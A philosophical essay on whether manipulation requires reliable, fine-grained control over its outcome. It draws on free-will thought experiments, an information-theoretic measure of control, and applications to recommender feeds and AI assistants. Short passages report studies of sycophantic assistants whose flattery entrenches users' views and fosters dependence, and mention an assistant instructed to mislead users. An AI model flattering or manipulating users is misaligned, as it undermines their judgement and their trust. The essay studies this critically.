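# Does manipulation require control over its outcome? The philosophical question and its application to AI influence

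## Manipulation and the question of control

Manipulation is a way of influencing what another person believes, feels, wants or does. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which works by giving honest reasons, and from coercion, which works by threats, but they disagree about how to define it. Part of the disagreement is about control, meaning how reliably and precisely an influencer must be able to produce the intended result before the influence counts as manipulation, or as some other wrong done to a person's mind.

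Two invented cases show the problem. In the first, Ben is about to leave for a week's holiday. His friend Ana wants him to stay, and she has known him long enough to know which remark will make him stay. She mentions lightly that his mother must be used to his being away by now, and Ben cancels the trip. Ana would also have known what to say if she had only wanted him to shorten it to a weekend. In the second, a social media feed's software orders posts by how likely each user is to click or comment. Over a month, the ordering leaves a million people slightly angrier than they would have been. Nobody at the company wanted this or could have predicted who would get angrier, or about what.

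It is easy to say that Ana manipulated Ben, but harder to call the feed manipulative. One explanation is that Ana controlled the outcome and the company did not. This explanation relies on a control requirement, which says that an influence is manipulative, or wrongful, only if the influencer has reliable and fine-grained control over its effects. But the cases also differ in intention and in the size of the effect. Ana had an aim, whereas nobody aimed at the anger, and she changed one person's plans completely, while the feed moved each of its users a little. Someone who hesitates to call the feed manipulative may be reacting to either of these differences, so the pair of cases can't show by itself that control is what matters. Intention and control can also exist without each other. Ana might have had the same aim but picked a remark that had no effect, and software can reliably push people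 towards some behaviour without intending anything.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, imagines two men who both want Valerie's money. Cody threatens to kill her unless she hands it over. Rick, who works for a charity, explains the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Cody coerces Valerie and Rick persuades her, but neither manipulates her. A natural first explanation is that she can see what each man is doing, whereas a manipulator hides it.

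Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion all fit this definition. Noggle thinks manipulation is easy enough to distinguish from force, but hard to distinguish from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion is hard to separate because a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% fatality rate, is telling the truth but may have chosen that wording to make the patient more likely to agree. Coercion is hard to separate because a friend who makes it plain that he will sulk for weeks unless he gets his way is making a threat of a sort, though a much milder one than Cody's.

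Manipulation can't be defined as all influence other than persuasion and coercion. Todd gives the example of a man who puts on cologne for a date. He offers no reasons and makes no threats, yet few people would call him a manipulator.

The word "manipulation" also covers two different activities. Noggle retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man called Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic but the admitting officer turns him away. Smith then climbs a water tower, and the police talk him down, bring him back and ask the clinic to admit him. The police now believe that Smith is a suicide risk. The admitting officer doesn't, but has no other options. Noggle calls what Smith did to the police psychological manipulation and what he did to the admitting officer situational manipulation. The question of control over another person's mind arises mainly with psychological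 manipulation.

### Which influences are manipulative, and which are wrong

Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative (the identification question) from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question).

How we define manipulation and whether we consider it always wrong constrain each other. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anyone, and even wearing cologne to appeal to someone would be wrong.

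Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. Most would let an interrogator play on a captured terrorist's emotions to find out where a bomb is, but they disagree about why this is permissible. On one view, manipulation always counts against an act, but here the lives saved outweigh it, so the interrogator should still prefer an honest method if he has one. On another, manipulation is presumed wrong, but some settings cancel that presumption entirely, just as a feint in football needs no excuse. When manipulation is wrong, the usual explanations are the harm it does, the damage to the target's autonomy (roughly, the capacity to run one's life by one's own judgement), and the insult of being handled like a device. The last is closest to the idea of control, since operating a device normally means being able to make it do what you want.

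The control requirement can be a claim about what counts as manipulation or about when manipulation wrongs someone. On the first reading, a clumsy guilt trip with little chance of working isn't manipulation. On the second, it may be manipulation, but it doesn't wrong anyone. A person could consistently accept one claim and reject the other.

### Three families of definition

Most definitions fall into three rough groups.

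The oldest intuition is that manipulation bypasses or impairs the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the model case if it worked as people imagine, with a hidden "Drink Coke" sending viewers to the fridge before they had thought about it. But it is hard to say how much an influence must interfere with reason to count as manipulation. If it must skip deliberation entirely, then guilt trips and nagging don't qualify, because their targets do deliberate. If any non-rational nudge to deliberation is enough, then even wearing cologne counts.

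Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, meaning that the manipulator gets the target to adopt a false belief, a misplaced emotion or some other faulty state of mind. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he gives Othello baseless suspicions. But parents may well give in to a teenager who nags for a new phone, even though they know exactly what is going on and have not been tricked.

Definitions of manipulation as pressure fit the teenager's case well. A doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug presses harder than a persuader but much less hard than a robber. Iago is a harder case for these definitions because he applies almost no pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

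Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why one word should apply to both. The question is still open. Noggle and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen each published a book on manipulation in 2025. Noggle defends a single definition, while Cohen denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions is adequate. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an issue for September 2026 in which the two debate each other.

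None of the three ideas, stated this simply, includes a condition about how often the influence has to work or how precisely the influencer can choose its result. Todd comes closest in these general discussions. He suspects that we hesitate to call wearing the cologne manipulative partly because the wearer relies on no special knowledge of his date's psychology. He also offers a rival explanation, that people who go on dates know about such tactics and accept them. He makes a similar point about a man who is paid for every car that reaches Minsk and who tells drivers bound for Pinsk that an accident has closed their road. Todd suspects that the drivers will feel duped but not manipulated, since the lie would have worked on anyone inclined to trust a stranger. Ana's remark, by contrast, would have worked on Ben and perhaps on nobody else.

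Special knowledge of a person often gives someone control over them, but it isn't the same as control. Ana could know Ben better than anyone else does and still misjudge his mood that morning. The man on the Minsk road, who knows nothing about the drivers, may succeed more often than she does. So even if Todd is right about why these cases feel different, it doesn't follow that reliability makes the difference.

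### Mind control in the free will debate

Philosophers also use the word "manipulation" for something more drastic. In a thought experiment from debates about free will, neuroscientists covertly implant a chip in Jones's brain that lets them give him whatever desires they like. They make him want to rob a store, and also want to be the sort of person who wants to rob stores, so that his desires don't conflict. Todd explains that philosophers use such stories against theories that count a person as free and responsible so long as he acts on desires he endorses. Jones passes that test, even though it seems absurd to hold him responsible. Other philosophers go further and argue that if the laws of nature and the distant past fix everything we do, we are all in Jones's position.

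The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this wholesale reprogramming "global manipulation" and calls guilt trips and similar tactics "ordinary manipulation". The neuroscientists have complete control by stipulation, so anyone who takes Jones as the model of a manipulated person will naturally come to think of control as central to manipulation. A nagging teenager has nothing close to that control. Todd adds that while the neuroscientists are certainly manipulating Jones, it would be odd to call them manipulative in the way one might call a relative manipulative, since their relation to him is roughly that of an engineer to a control panel. Intuitions about Jones are therefore weak evidence about Ana and Ben, and even weaker evidence about a feed.

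### Wrongs that are not manipulation

An influence can be wrong even if it is not manipulation. The drivers who end up in Minsk have been wronged, whether or not we call it manipulation, and so has Valerie when Cody threatens her. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Douglas (2026), in *Protecting Minds*, defends a right against interference with the mind, which some conditioning techniques can infringe, such as loot boxes, the paid lucky dips in computer games. If either of them is right, deciding that the feed does not manipulate its users would still leave most of the moral question unanswered.

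### Feeds and assistants

A recommender system is software that decides which items each user of a platform sees, and in what order. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes the process in four stages, following an account by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray. The platform first removes or flags items that break its rules. From what remains, which may be millions of items, the software filters out all but 500 or so that might plausibly interest this user. It then scores each of those by how engaging it predicts the user will find it. Finally it adjusts the order, for instance so that one creator doesn't fill the whole screen. A simplified version of the scoring rule looks like this:

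Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time) − 6 · Pr(fake account) − 7 · Pr(low-quality news) − 10 · Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" is a probability that the software estimates, and dwell time is how long the user lingers on the item. The company chooses the weights, and in this version a predicted share counts as much as ten predicted likes. No term represents what the user will believe or feel afterwards, so a furious comment counts as much as a grateful one. Brown points out that the behaviour used to make the predictions is ambiguous too. A person who stops on a video for twelve seconds may enjoy it, hate it, or have looked up because their spouse said something.

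The example of a million people made slightly angrier is plausible. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which volunteers installed a browser extension that re-ordered their X feeds for a week during the 2024 US election season. One group saw extra posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, about eleven a day on average. While scrolling, these people rated their anger about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than a comparison group did. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so the effect was probably short-lived. Across all groups, 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of X. Rates of reposting and favouriting didn't change significantly either, so a company watching only those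 numbers might never have found out about the effect. Because the researchers chose the intervention deliberately, the study can't show how often platforms produce the same result by accident, but it does show that a small change in ordering is enough.

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks for its user through conversation. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a November report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Unlike a feed, which can only arrange what other people have posted, an assistant writes each sentence for the person it is talking to and can adjust the next one to the reply, which makes it more like Ana. Someone else can also give it an aim to pursue. In one experiment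 that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to AI systems and by 9 after they talked to other humans.

Assistants also have effects that nobody intended. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on how discussing a quarrel with a flattering assistant affects people. Participants became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to reconcile, and they trusted the flattering assistant more. Because developers train models partly on users' approval, training can reinforce flattery without anyone intending these effects.

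People who test AI systems for manipulation need to define it before they can measure it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". If "deliberately" is meant literally, the flattering assistant probably falls outside the definition, regardless of how it affects people's friendships. Requiring control over the outcome would exclude more cases, including an assistant that someone has instructed to mislead users and that succeeds with one in fifty of them, which would be twenty million people if it had a billion users.

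## What control over another person's mind means

Control over what another person comes to think, want or do requires both reliability and grain. Reliability is how often an influencer's attempts produce the outcome they aim at, across the people and circumstances they might face. Grain is how many different outcomes they can choose between. If Ana can make Ben either cancel his trip or shorten it, her influence has finer grain than if she could only make him cancel. A light switch is reliable but has only two settings, while a dimmer with a loose wire has dozens but often fails to reach the one you wanted. Reliability and grain both come in degrees, so control does too.

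A way of influencing someone can be reliable and still have only one effect. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a case in which you are on your way to the opening of a play with a friend who only grudgingly agreed to come. Halfway there, he sets off your compulsive tendency to check the stove, and you turn back and miss the play, as he intended. Even if this trick worked every time, he could use it only to send you home, not to make you enjoy the play or leave at the interval.

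### Orders, home runs and darts

The idea of grain closely resembles David Lewis's account of what makes one event the cause of another, in *Causation as Influence* (2000). Lewis imagines a sergeant and a major who shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Either order alone would have been enough, but the soldiers know that they must obey the senior officer if orders conflict. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" or "Take cover!", they would have done that instead, whereas changing the sergeant's order would have made no difference. Lewis concludes that they advanced because of the major. He says that one event influences another if a substantial range of changes to the first would have led to a range of different versions of the second. Influence in this sense comes in degrees, depending on how many and how varied the changes to the cause are, and on how much the results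 differ.

The soldiers did exactly what the sergeant ordered, but he had no control over what they did because they were obeying the major. If the major had lost his voice that morning, they would have obeyed the sergeant. So we can't say how much control someone has without saying what else we are holding fixed.

Lewis also retells a thought experiment of Harry Frankfurt's, about another Jones. A neuroscientist knows how she wants Jones to behave and can read his brain. She sees that he is going to do what she wants anyway, so she does nothing. If she had seen that he was about to do something else, she would have taken over his brain and made him do what she wanted. Jones would therefore have done the same thing whatever state his brain had started in. Lewis calls this pattern, in which many different causes lead to a single effect, "funneling". Presumably Jones would have done something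 else if she had wanted something else. The neuroscientist therefore has about as much control over Jones as anyone could have, yet she hasn't manipulated him, because she hasn't done anything to him. So control isn't sufficient for manipulation, but a control requirement is only the claim that it is necessary.

Lewis considered only deterministic laws, so his account doesn't cover a remark that works seven times in ten. The philosopher James Woodward's work on causation in biology fits such cases better. As Calcott (2017) summarises it, Woodward distinguishes the stability of a causal relationship (how robust it is across different contexts) from its specificity (how much fine-grained control the cause has over its effects). Stability corresponds roughly to reliability, and specificity to grain. The match is inexact because a causal relationship can be stable without anyone wanting its result,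 whereas an influencer is reliable only at achieving something they aim at.

The aim is central to the definition of control in Shepherd (2013), *The contours of control*. How much control a person has in carrying out an intention is given by their success rate when they try across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. In Shepherd's example, Frankie is a hopeless batter whom a film has convinced that he only needs to believe in himself. He shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. He intended to hit one and his swing caused it, but he had hardly any control over it, because he couldn't do it again. If the ball had come in one mile an hour faster, or an inch higher, he would almost certainly have missed.

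A single success or failure doesn't show whether someone has control. In *The Shape of Agency* (2021), Shepherd mentions that 40% is a great success rate for three-point shots in basketball games, so even very good players miss most of them.

The success rate also depends on how precisely we describe the aim. Shepherd's dart player, Bill, throws at the bullseye a hundred times. He hits it 11 times, but lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. Similarly, Ana might nearly always get Ben to change his plans in some way, but much less often get the particular change she had in mind. A claim that an influencer "usually succeeds" is therefore hard to assess without knowing what counted as success.

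Control also depends on the circumstances. An amateur darts player may be good with his own darts in his own pub and poor everywhere else, while a professional is good in any venue. Ana is like the amateur, since what works on Ben might not work on his brother. Shepherd concludes that a person's control is more like a many-dimensional histogram than a single number, and that we shouldn't always expect a clear answer about who has more of it. Most of his examples involve people controlling their own movements, but his definition also covers control with respect to a goal, and it doesn't rule out goals such as keeping Ben at home.

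### Four influencers

We can put numbers on this with a simplified example. Four candidates are running for mayor, and undecided voters, if left alone, are equally likely to back any of them. An influencer draws one candidate's name from a hat, then tries to get a voter to back that candidate. Four influencers play this game many times.

The precise influencer gets the voter to back the candidate named on the slip 90% of the time, and the other three candidates split the rest evenly. The weak influencer succeeds 28% of the time, and each of the other candidates gets 24%. The one-way influencer has only one speech. Whichever name is on the slip, 90% of voters who hear it back a candidate called Lee, and the rest split evenly among the other three. The disruptive influencer confuses voters, so everyone who listens to him abandons the view they were forming and settles on a candidate at random.

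| Influencer | Voter backs the candidate on the slip | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise | 90% | about 1.37 bits |
| Weak | 28% | about 0.003 bits |
| One-way | 25% on average | 0 bits |
| Disruptive | 25% | 0 bits |

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty you remove by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose you want to know which candidate a voter ended up with after meeting the precise influencer. If you haven't seen the slip, all four candidates are equally likely, so you need to ask whether it is one of the first two and then which of the remaining pair it is. Your uncertainty is therefore 2 bits. If the influencer never failed, seeing the slip would remove all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information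 between the slip and the voter's final candidate would be 2 bits. If she had no effect at all, it would be zero.

To calculate it, take each possible combination of aim and outcome, and divide the chance of that outcome given that aim by the overall chance of that outcome. Then take the logarithm to base 2, and average the results according to how often each combination occurs:

I = Σ p(aim, outcome) × log₂ [ p(outcome given aim) ÷ p(outcome) ]

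With the precise influencer, the candidate on the slip has a 90% chance instead of 25%. That is 3.6 times as high, and the logarithm of 3.6 is 1.85. Each other candidate has a chance of 3.3% instead of 25%, or 0.133 times as high, and the logarithm of 0.133 is −2.91. The average is 0.9 × 1.85 − 0.1 × 2.91, or about 1.37 bits. The same sum for the weak influencer gives about 0.003 bits, so her slip is almost useless for guessing what any one voter will do. (Over a million voters her small edge would almost certainly put the chosen candidate first, so control over a group is a different matter from control over a person.)

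The one-way influencer scores zero because you can bet on Lee without looking at the slip. Her effect is as large as the precise influencer's, since each adds 65 percentage points to one candidate's support, but she can't choose which candidate. The disruptive influencer also scores zero. A poll of the whole group would show no effect, since each candidate still has a quarter of the voters, but about three quarters of the people he talked to now back someone they otherwise wouldn't have.

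This use of mutual information follows Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015). *Measuring Causal Specificity* proposed an information-based measure of specificity and tried it on a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA from DNA. The paper also showed that a cause's specificity isn't well defined until you specify the probability of each of its states. In the mayoral example, the states are the names in the hat. If every slip had "Lee" written on it, all four influencers would score zero, including the precise one, because nobody could learn anything from a slip.

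Control also depends on the range of options. If the one-way influencer tosses a coin, giving her speech on heads and leaving the voter alone on tails, the coin carries about 0.34 bits of information about what the voter will do. Anyone who can keep quiet has at least on-off control, even if they have no finer control. The friend with the stove trick has this much control over you, since he can choose whether you go to the play or go home.

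This makes it hard to judge how much control real influencers have, because they usually want only one thing. Ana wanted Ben to stay, and he stayed, but nothing she did that day shows whether she could have got him to go away for just the weekend. To find out, we would need to know what would have happened if she had wanted that. Experimenters who want to measure control therefore have to vary the influencer's aim themselves.

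Another limit of mutual information is that it doesn't measure whether the influencer gets what she wants. An influencer might be so irritating that people do the opposite of what she asks. When her slip has Lee's name on it, 90% of voters back Lee's main rival, and when it has the rival's, 90% back Lee. The other two candidates are paired in the same way. She scores 1.37 bits, as much as the precise influencer, but succeeds about 3% of the time. It would be odd to call this control, although she would have plenty of it if she noticed the pattern and started asking for the opposite of what she wanted.

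A single score can also hide the difference between how reliably an influencer can control the outcome and how finely they can control it. An influencer who can hit any of the four targets about 81% of the time scores roughly 1 bit. Another influencer can always decide whether a voter ends up with one of the two left-wing candidates or one of the two right-wing ones, but not which of the pair. This control is perfectly reliable but coarser, and it also scores 1 bit. The whole table of aims and outcomes is therefore a better guide than either the score or the success rate alone.

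### Intention, foresight, secrecy and size

Frankie intended to hit a home run but lacked control over whether he did. Someone can also have the means of control without the intention. A father might have a small daughter who reliably picks up his exact moods. She is cheerful, anxious or bored when he is, but he has never noticed and isn't trying to produce any of these feelings. He has the means to control her feelings and could start using it. On Shepherd's account he isn't yet exercising control, because an agent does that only in the service of a mental state that sets a goal, such as an intention. But Shepherd accepts that engineers and biologists also speak of control in a looser sense, in systems that have goal-states but may not be agents. That sense would include software.

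Foreseeing an effect is also different from controlling it. A doctor who has to tell a patient that she has a serious illness may know exactly how upset she will be, but have no way of making her feel anything else. A market trader might learn by trial and error to talk customers into buying whichever fruit he needs to sell, but be so unsure of himself that he expects to fail each time. Whether he has control depends on whether control requires knowledge. Carter and Shepherd review several theories on which control requires either knowledge that something is the case or knowledge of how to do something, and argue that none of them works. If they are right, the trader's doubts are no reason to think he lacks control.

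Control need not be hidden, although the neuroscientists in the thought experiments work in secret. The major shouts his orders in front of everyone, and the soldiers do precisely what he tells them. Hidden influence can also be weak or crude. In another of Gorin's cases, a ninety-year-old patient is adamant that she wants an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks would be futile. He quotes the fatality rate instead of the survival rate, and she decides to refuse the treatment, unaware that the wording made the difference. But the doctor had only two wordings to choose from, and quoting the fatality rate might not have changed a different patient's mind.

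The example of the one-way influencer showed that someone can have a large effect on you without much control over which effect it is. It's also possible to have a great deal of control over a small effect. Suppose a colleague can reliably raise or lower your mood very slightly whenever she likes. You might never notice, and it might never matter, but she would still have more control over your mood than a stranger who ruined your week by accident.

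### Steering and resisting

People also call influence "controlling" when it is hard to resist. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King use the word this way to describe a physician whose displeasure a patient finds awkward to defy. Control in this sense depends on the target's power to refuse, not on how reliably or finely the influencer can steer them.

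A satellite navigation system can steer most drivers, street by street, to any address in the country, but it is very easy to resist because a driver can ignore it or turn it off. Neighbours who play loud music every night have an influence that is hard to resist but that they can't steer. You may have no way to escape the noise, and after a month it may have changed how you feel about your job, your marriage and the neighbourhood. But the neighbours couldn't have chosen any of those changes, even if they had wanted to.

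The two are connected, because an influencer who meets a lot of successful resistance won't be reliable. But people often can resist and don't want to, as with the drivers, and an influence that nobody can resist may still have results that nobody can choose. So anyone who argues that wrongful influence must be "controlling" needs to say whether that means hard to resist or steerable. The noise meets only the first condition and the navigation system only the second, though meeting a necessary condition doesn't make either of them wrong. An argument for one condition doesn't support the other unless it also gives a reason to think they go together.

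### Three versions of the control requirement

With control defined as reliability and grain together, the two readings of the control requirement can be put more exactly, and a third added:

- Conceptual: an influence without control over its outcome isn't manipulation.
- Moral: an influence without control over its outcome doesn't wrong the person influenced.
- Graded: other things being equal, the less control an influencer has, the lesser the wrong.

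One clear case of manipulation without control would be enough to refute the conceptual version.

The moral version is more ambitious. The man who lies to drivers about the road to Pinsk can send them to Minsk but nowhere else. If having only this switch isn't enough for control, the moral version implies that he doesn't wrong them, which is very hard to believe. A defender could reply that a switch is enough. Or they could restrict the claim to the wrong of taking charge of someone's mind, and accept that lying is wrong for its own reasons. The restricted claim would be easier to defend, but showing that someone lacked control would then no longer show that they did nothing wrong.

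Both of these versions need a threshold, because almost everyone who tries to control another person has some control, but almost no one has complete control. The threshold for reliability must be well below 90% if ordinary manipulators are to meet it. Most of us would readily call a con artist a manipulator even if he fooled only two people in five. The threshold for grain is harder to set. Someone who only ever wants one outcome may have no use for the ability to produce others, and it isn't obvious why the person he influences should care whether he has it.

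The graded version needs no threshold, and a person can accept it while rejecting the other two. It is also harder to refute, since a critic has to find two equally wrong influences that differ only in control. But it needs a way to compare amounts of control, and different measures give very different results. The precise influencer beats chance by 65 percentage points and the weak influencer by 3, so the weak influencer has about a twentieth as much control by success rate, but about a four-hundredth as much by mutual information. Anyone who holds that less control makes an influence less wrong has to say which of these figures, if either, determines how much less.

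## Arguments for requiring control

People who find out that someone has manipulated them sometimes say that the decision wasn't really their own. The best argument for a control requirement starts from that complaint. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Manipulation wrongs people by subjecting their will to someone else's.
2. Your will is subject to someone else's only if they can determine what it does.
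3. So an influence that gives the influencer no control over the outcome isn't manipulation.

This subjection argument distinguishes Ana's case from the feed's, because Ben's will was subject to Ana's, at least for that week, whereas no user's will was subject to the company's.

The argument is a reconstruction. Massimo Renzo comes close to the first premise when he writes that a manipulator uses the target's own agency for the manipulator's ends. Gideon Yaffe and Marcela Herdova, who write about free will, come close to the second. None of them states the conclusion. The nearest claim comes from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who hold that in thought experiments where earlier events fix everything that happens, a manipulator would have to predict perfectly what the victim will do. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, reject even this, because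 people carry out long-term plans, and control and manipulate one another, without perfect foresight. The claim is also only about the manipulators in these thought experiments, such as goddesses and neuroscientists, so it wouldn't follow that ordinary manipulation, such as a guilt trip, requires anything similar.

What the argument proves depends on what its first premise means. If all manipulation subjects one will to another, the conclusion follows. But the premise may mean only that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it subjects one will to another. In that case, an influence without control could still be harmless manipulation. On either reading, an influence without control could wrong people in another way, as a lie does. The argument therefore doesn't establish the moral version of the control requirement, which holds that an influence without control wrongs nobody.

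### Levers and machines

Much of the first premise's appeal comes from the way people describe manipulators as pulling strings and pushing buttons. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". An honest adviser gives you a reason because it supports the conclusion, while a manipulator cares only whether it will move you and so may choose a bad reason if it is more persuasive than a good one.

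Mills's talk of levers suggests that manipulators have control, since levers are for controlling things. But Mills is describing what the manipulator takes an interest in, and a lever can be stuck when you pull it. An estate agent who tells every visitor that another buyer is coming at four is using reasons as levers, even if most visitors leave unpersuaded. If the way he treats them is insulting, it is insulting whether or not the tactic works.

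In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are too entangled for the contrast between them to define manipulation. Instead, some features of an influence gradually change until we start to see the influencer as operating the other person like a machine. Cohen calls this "mechanification" and thinks that to see an influence this way is to see it as manipulation.

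Despite this metaphor, Cohen doesn't require control. He lists ten criteria that count towards calling something manipulation, none of which is necessary. They include the kind and intensity of the influencer's intention, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological weakness, and making the target a pawn in a grand plan. The list doesn't include how dependably the influence works. A person who responds as predictably as a vending machine presumably fits the metaphor better than one who doesn't, but that would make control another criterion that counts towards manipulation, not a necessary condition.

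Cohen also rejects the premise that manipulation wrongs people by subjecting them to another's power. In another chapter of the same book, *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, he answers the charge that this power makes manipulation inherently disrespectful. He argues that people often need manipulation to show respect, for instance when being polite or protecting someone's privacy. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he adds that none of the features that could make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. His examples include calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier.

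Sarah Buss similarly thinks that romantic love often involves a good deal of manipulation, and may even require it, and that a person who values their autonomy wouldn't rationally object to all of it. A defender of the subjection argument can answer that courtship and tact aren't wrongful manipulation. That seems right, but it means giving up the claim that all manipulation subjects one will to another, or at least the claim that subjection is always wrong. The argument needs both claims to show that an influence without control isn't manipulation at all.

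### Scales of control

The premise that subjection requires control needs an account of what it is to determine another person's choice. The best-known discussion of "controlling" influence is in a work of medical ethics, *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp with Nancy King. Its chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* treats informed consent, in one of its two senses, as a patient's autonomous authorization of what the doctor does, which requires the patient to be substantially free of control by others. The book places influences on a scale from fully controlling to fully noncontrolling. Coercion is always controlling, rational persuasion never is, and the influences in between, which include manipulation, are controlling to different degrees.

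Like the book's example of the intimidating physician, the scale is about how easily a person can resist an influence, not how well the influencer can steer the outcome. For setting policy, Faden and Beauchamp propose asking what an average person could easily resist. This suits their purpose, because someone deciding whether a signature on a consent form is valid needs to know whether the patient could have refused, not whether the physician could have got her to sign something else.

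In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, Saghai (2013) uses the same idea to assess nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Saghai counts an influence as substantially noncontrolling if the person can easily resist it. To resist, the person must be able to detect, consciously or not, that what they are about to do conflicts with their goals, and be able to stop themselves. Saghai uses the term "prods" for influences that work much like nudges but aren't easy to resist.

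In one of Saghai's examples, researchers told people that they had liked asparagus as children. The researchers presented their questionnaires as part of a study of food and personality, so participants had no reason to suspect that anyone was trying to change their tastes. Saghai thinks this made the influence hard to resist. His verdict doesn't depend on whether the researchers could have made people like some other vegetable, or on how many people the suggestion worked on. The cafeteria manager can put any dish she likes at eye level, which may give her more power to steer choices than the asparagus researchers had, but a customer who wants cake can still easily take it.

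Saghai doesn't support the first premise either. He says the degree of control matters morally, but denies that substantial control makes an influence wrong. In his view, such an influence needs special justification only when it interferes with choices that shape a person's life.

Wertheimer, in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?* (2013), doubts that a scale is the right model. He thinks that whether an influence is compatible with freedom depends on how it works, not on how controlling it is. If someone makes you an offer far better than anything you have now, you will almost certainly accept, perhaps gladly. The offer is hard to resist, but it would be odd to say that it subjects your will to the other person's. So determining someone's choice, in the sense the argument requires, must involve more than a high success rate.

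Manipulation can be mapped on two axes, one running from persuasion to coercion and the other from persuasion to outright lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sapir Handelman (2009) adds a third axis for the level of control. This gives some support to the control requirement, because a third axis is useful only if two equally deceptive and equally forceful influences can differ in control. But the axis doesn't set a minimum level of control that an influence must have to count as manipulation.

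### Puppets, storms and lucky surgeons

Support for the second premise, with control understood as steering, comes mainly from the free will debate. De Marco and Cyr discuss theories they call manipulator-focused. According to these theories, the victims in manipulation thought experiments are less free, or less responsible for what they do, because they are subject to another agent's will. Some writers express this by calling the victims puppets.

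Yaffe imagines a child whom someone shuts in a dark room from an early age so that he will grow up docile and never threaten a certain monarch. A second child grows up in the same conditions by misfortune. If the first child began to turn rebellious, Yaffe says, his captor would notice and put him back on course, whereas the second would turn out differently, so fewer lives are open to the first child. Yaffe adds that this depends on the captor's power. A monarch who wants to prevent a rescue but can't control his own servants doesn't limit the child's freedom in the same way. This is about as close as anyone comes to saying that one person's will is subject to another person only if that other person can determine what it does.

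Herdova lists six typical marks of being another person's tool. One is that you would have done or thought something else if the manipulator had wanted you to. This is very close to what "grain" means here, but she doesn't claim that any of the six is necessary.

Deery and Nahmias compare the manipulator's control with the victim's. In a case they take from Alfred Mele, a goddess, Diana, wants a particular event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the state of the universe to create a zygote that will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about. Suppose that Ernie decides to steal something, but his sister texts him to say that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets about the theft. His decision would then have failed to produce the theft, but Diana's would still have succeeded, because she would have foreseen the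 text and designed him differently. Her decision is therefore a better predictor of Ernie's action than his own decision is, and Deery and Nahmias conclude that she, not Ernie, is the source of that action.

Ordinary manipulators fall far short of this standard. Once Ben has decided to cancel his holiday, his decision predicts what he will do much better than Ana's remark did. If manipulating Ben required Ana to be the source of his action in Deery and Nahmias's sense, she wouldn't have manipulated him. But their theory is meant to explain when people are responsible for what they do, and Ben may be fully responsible for cancelling even though Ana manipulated him into it.

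De Marco and Cyr test theories like these with the case of a woman called Sally. She goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth, and overnight a team of psychologists replaces her values with a killer's. The next day she murders her neighbour George. Many people think she isn't responsible. But they tend to say the same about Natalie, whom nobody controls. She undergoes the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm over her house. Rival theories can explain both cases on the grounds that the new values bypassed the women's capacities to assess and revise what they care about.

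A defender of the subjection argument can fairly reply that the argument is about being wronged, not being responsible. A storm can't wrong anyone, so what happened to Sally is worse in at least one respect than what happened to Natalie. But unlike the storm, the psychologists are agents, had a plan, and had control over whether it succeeded, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

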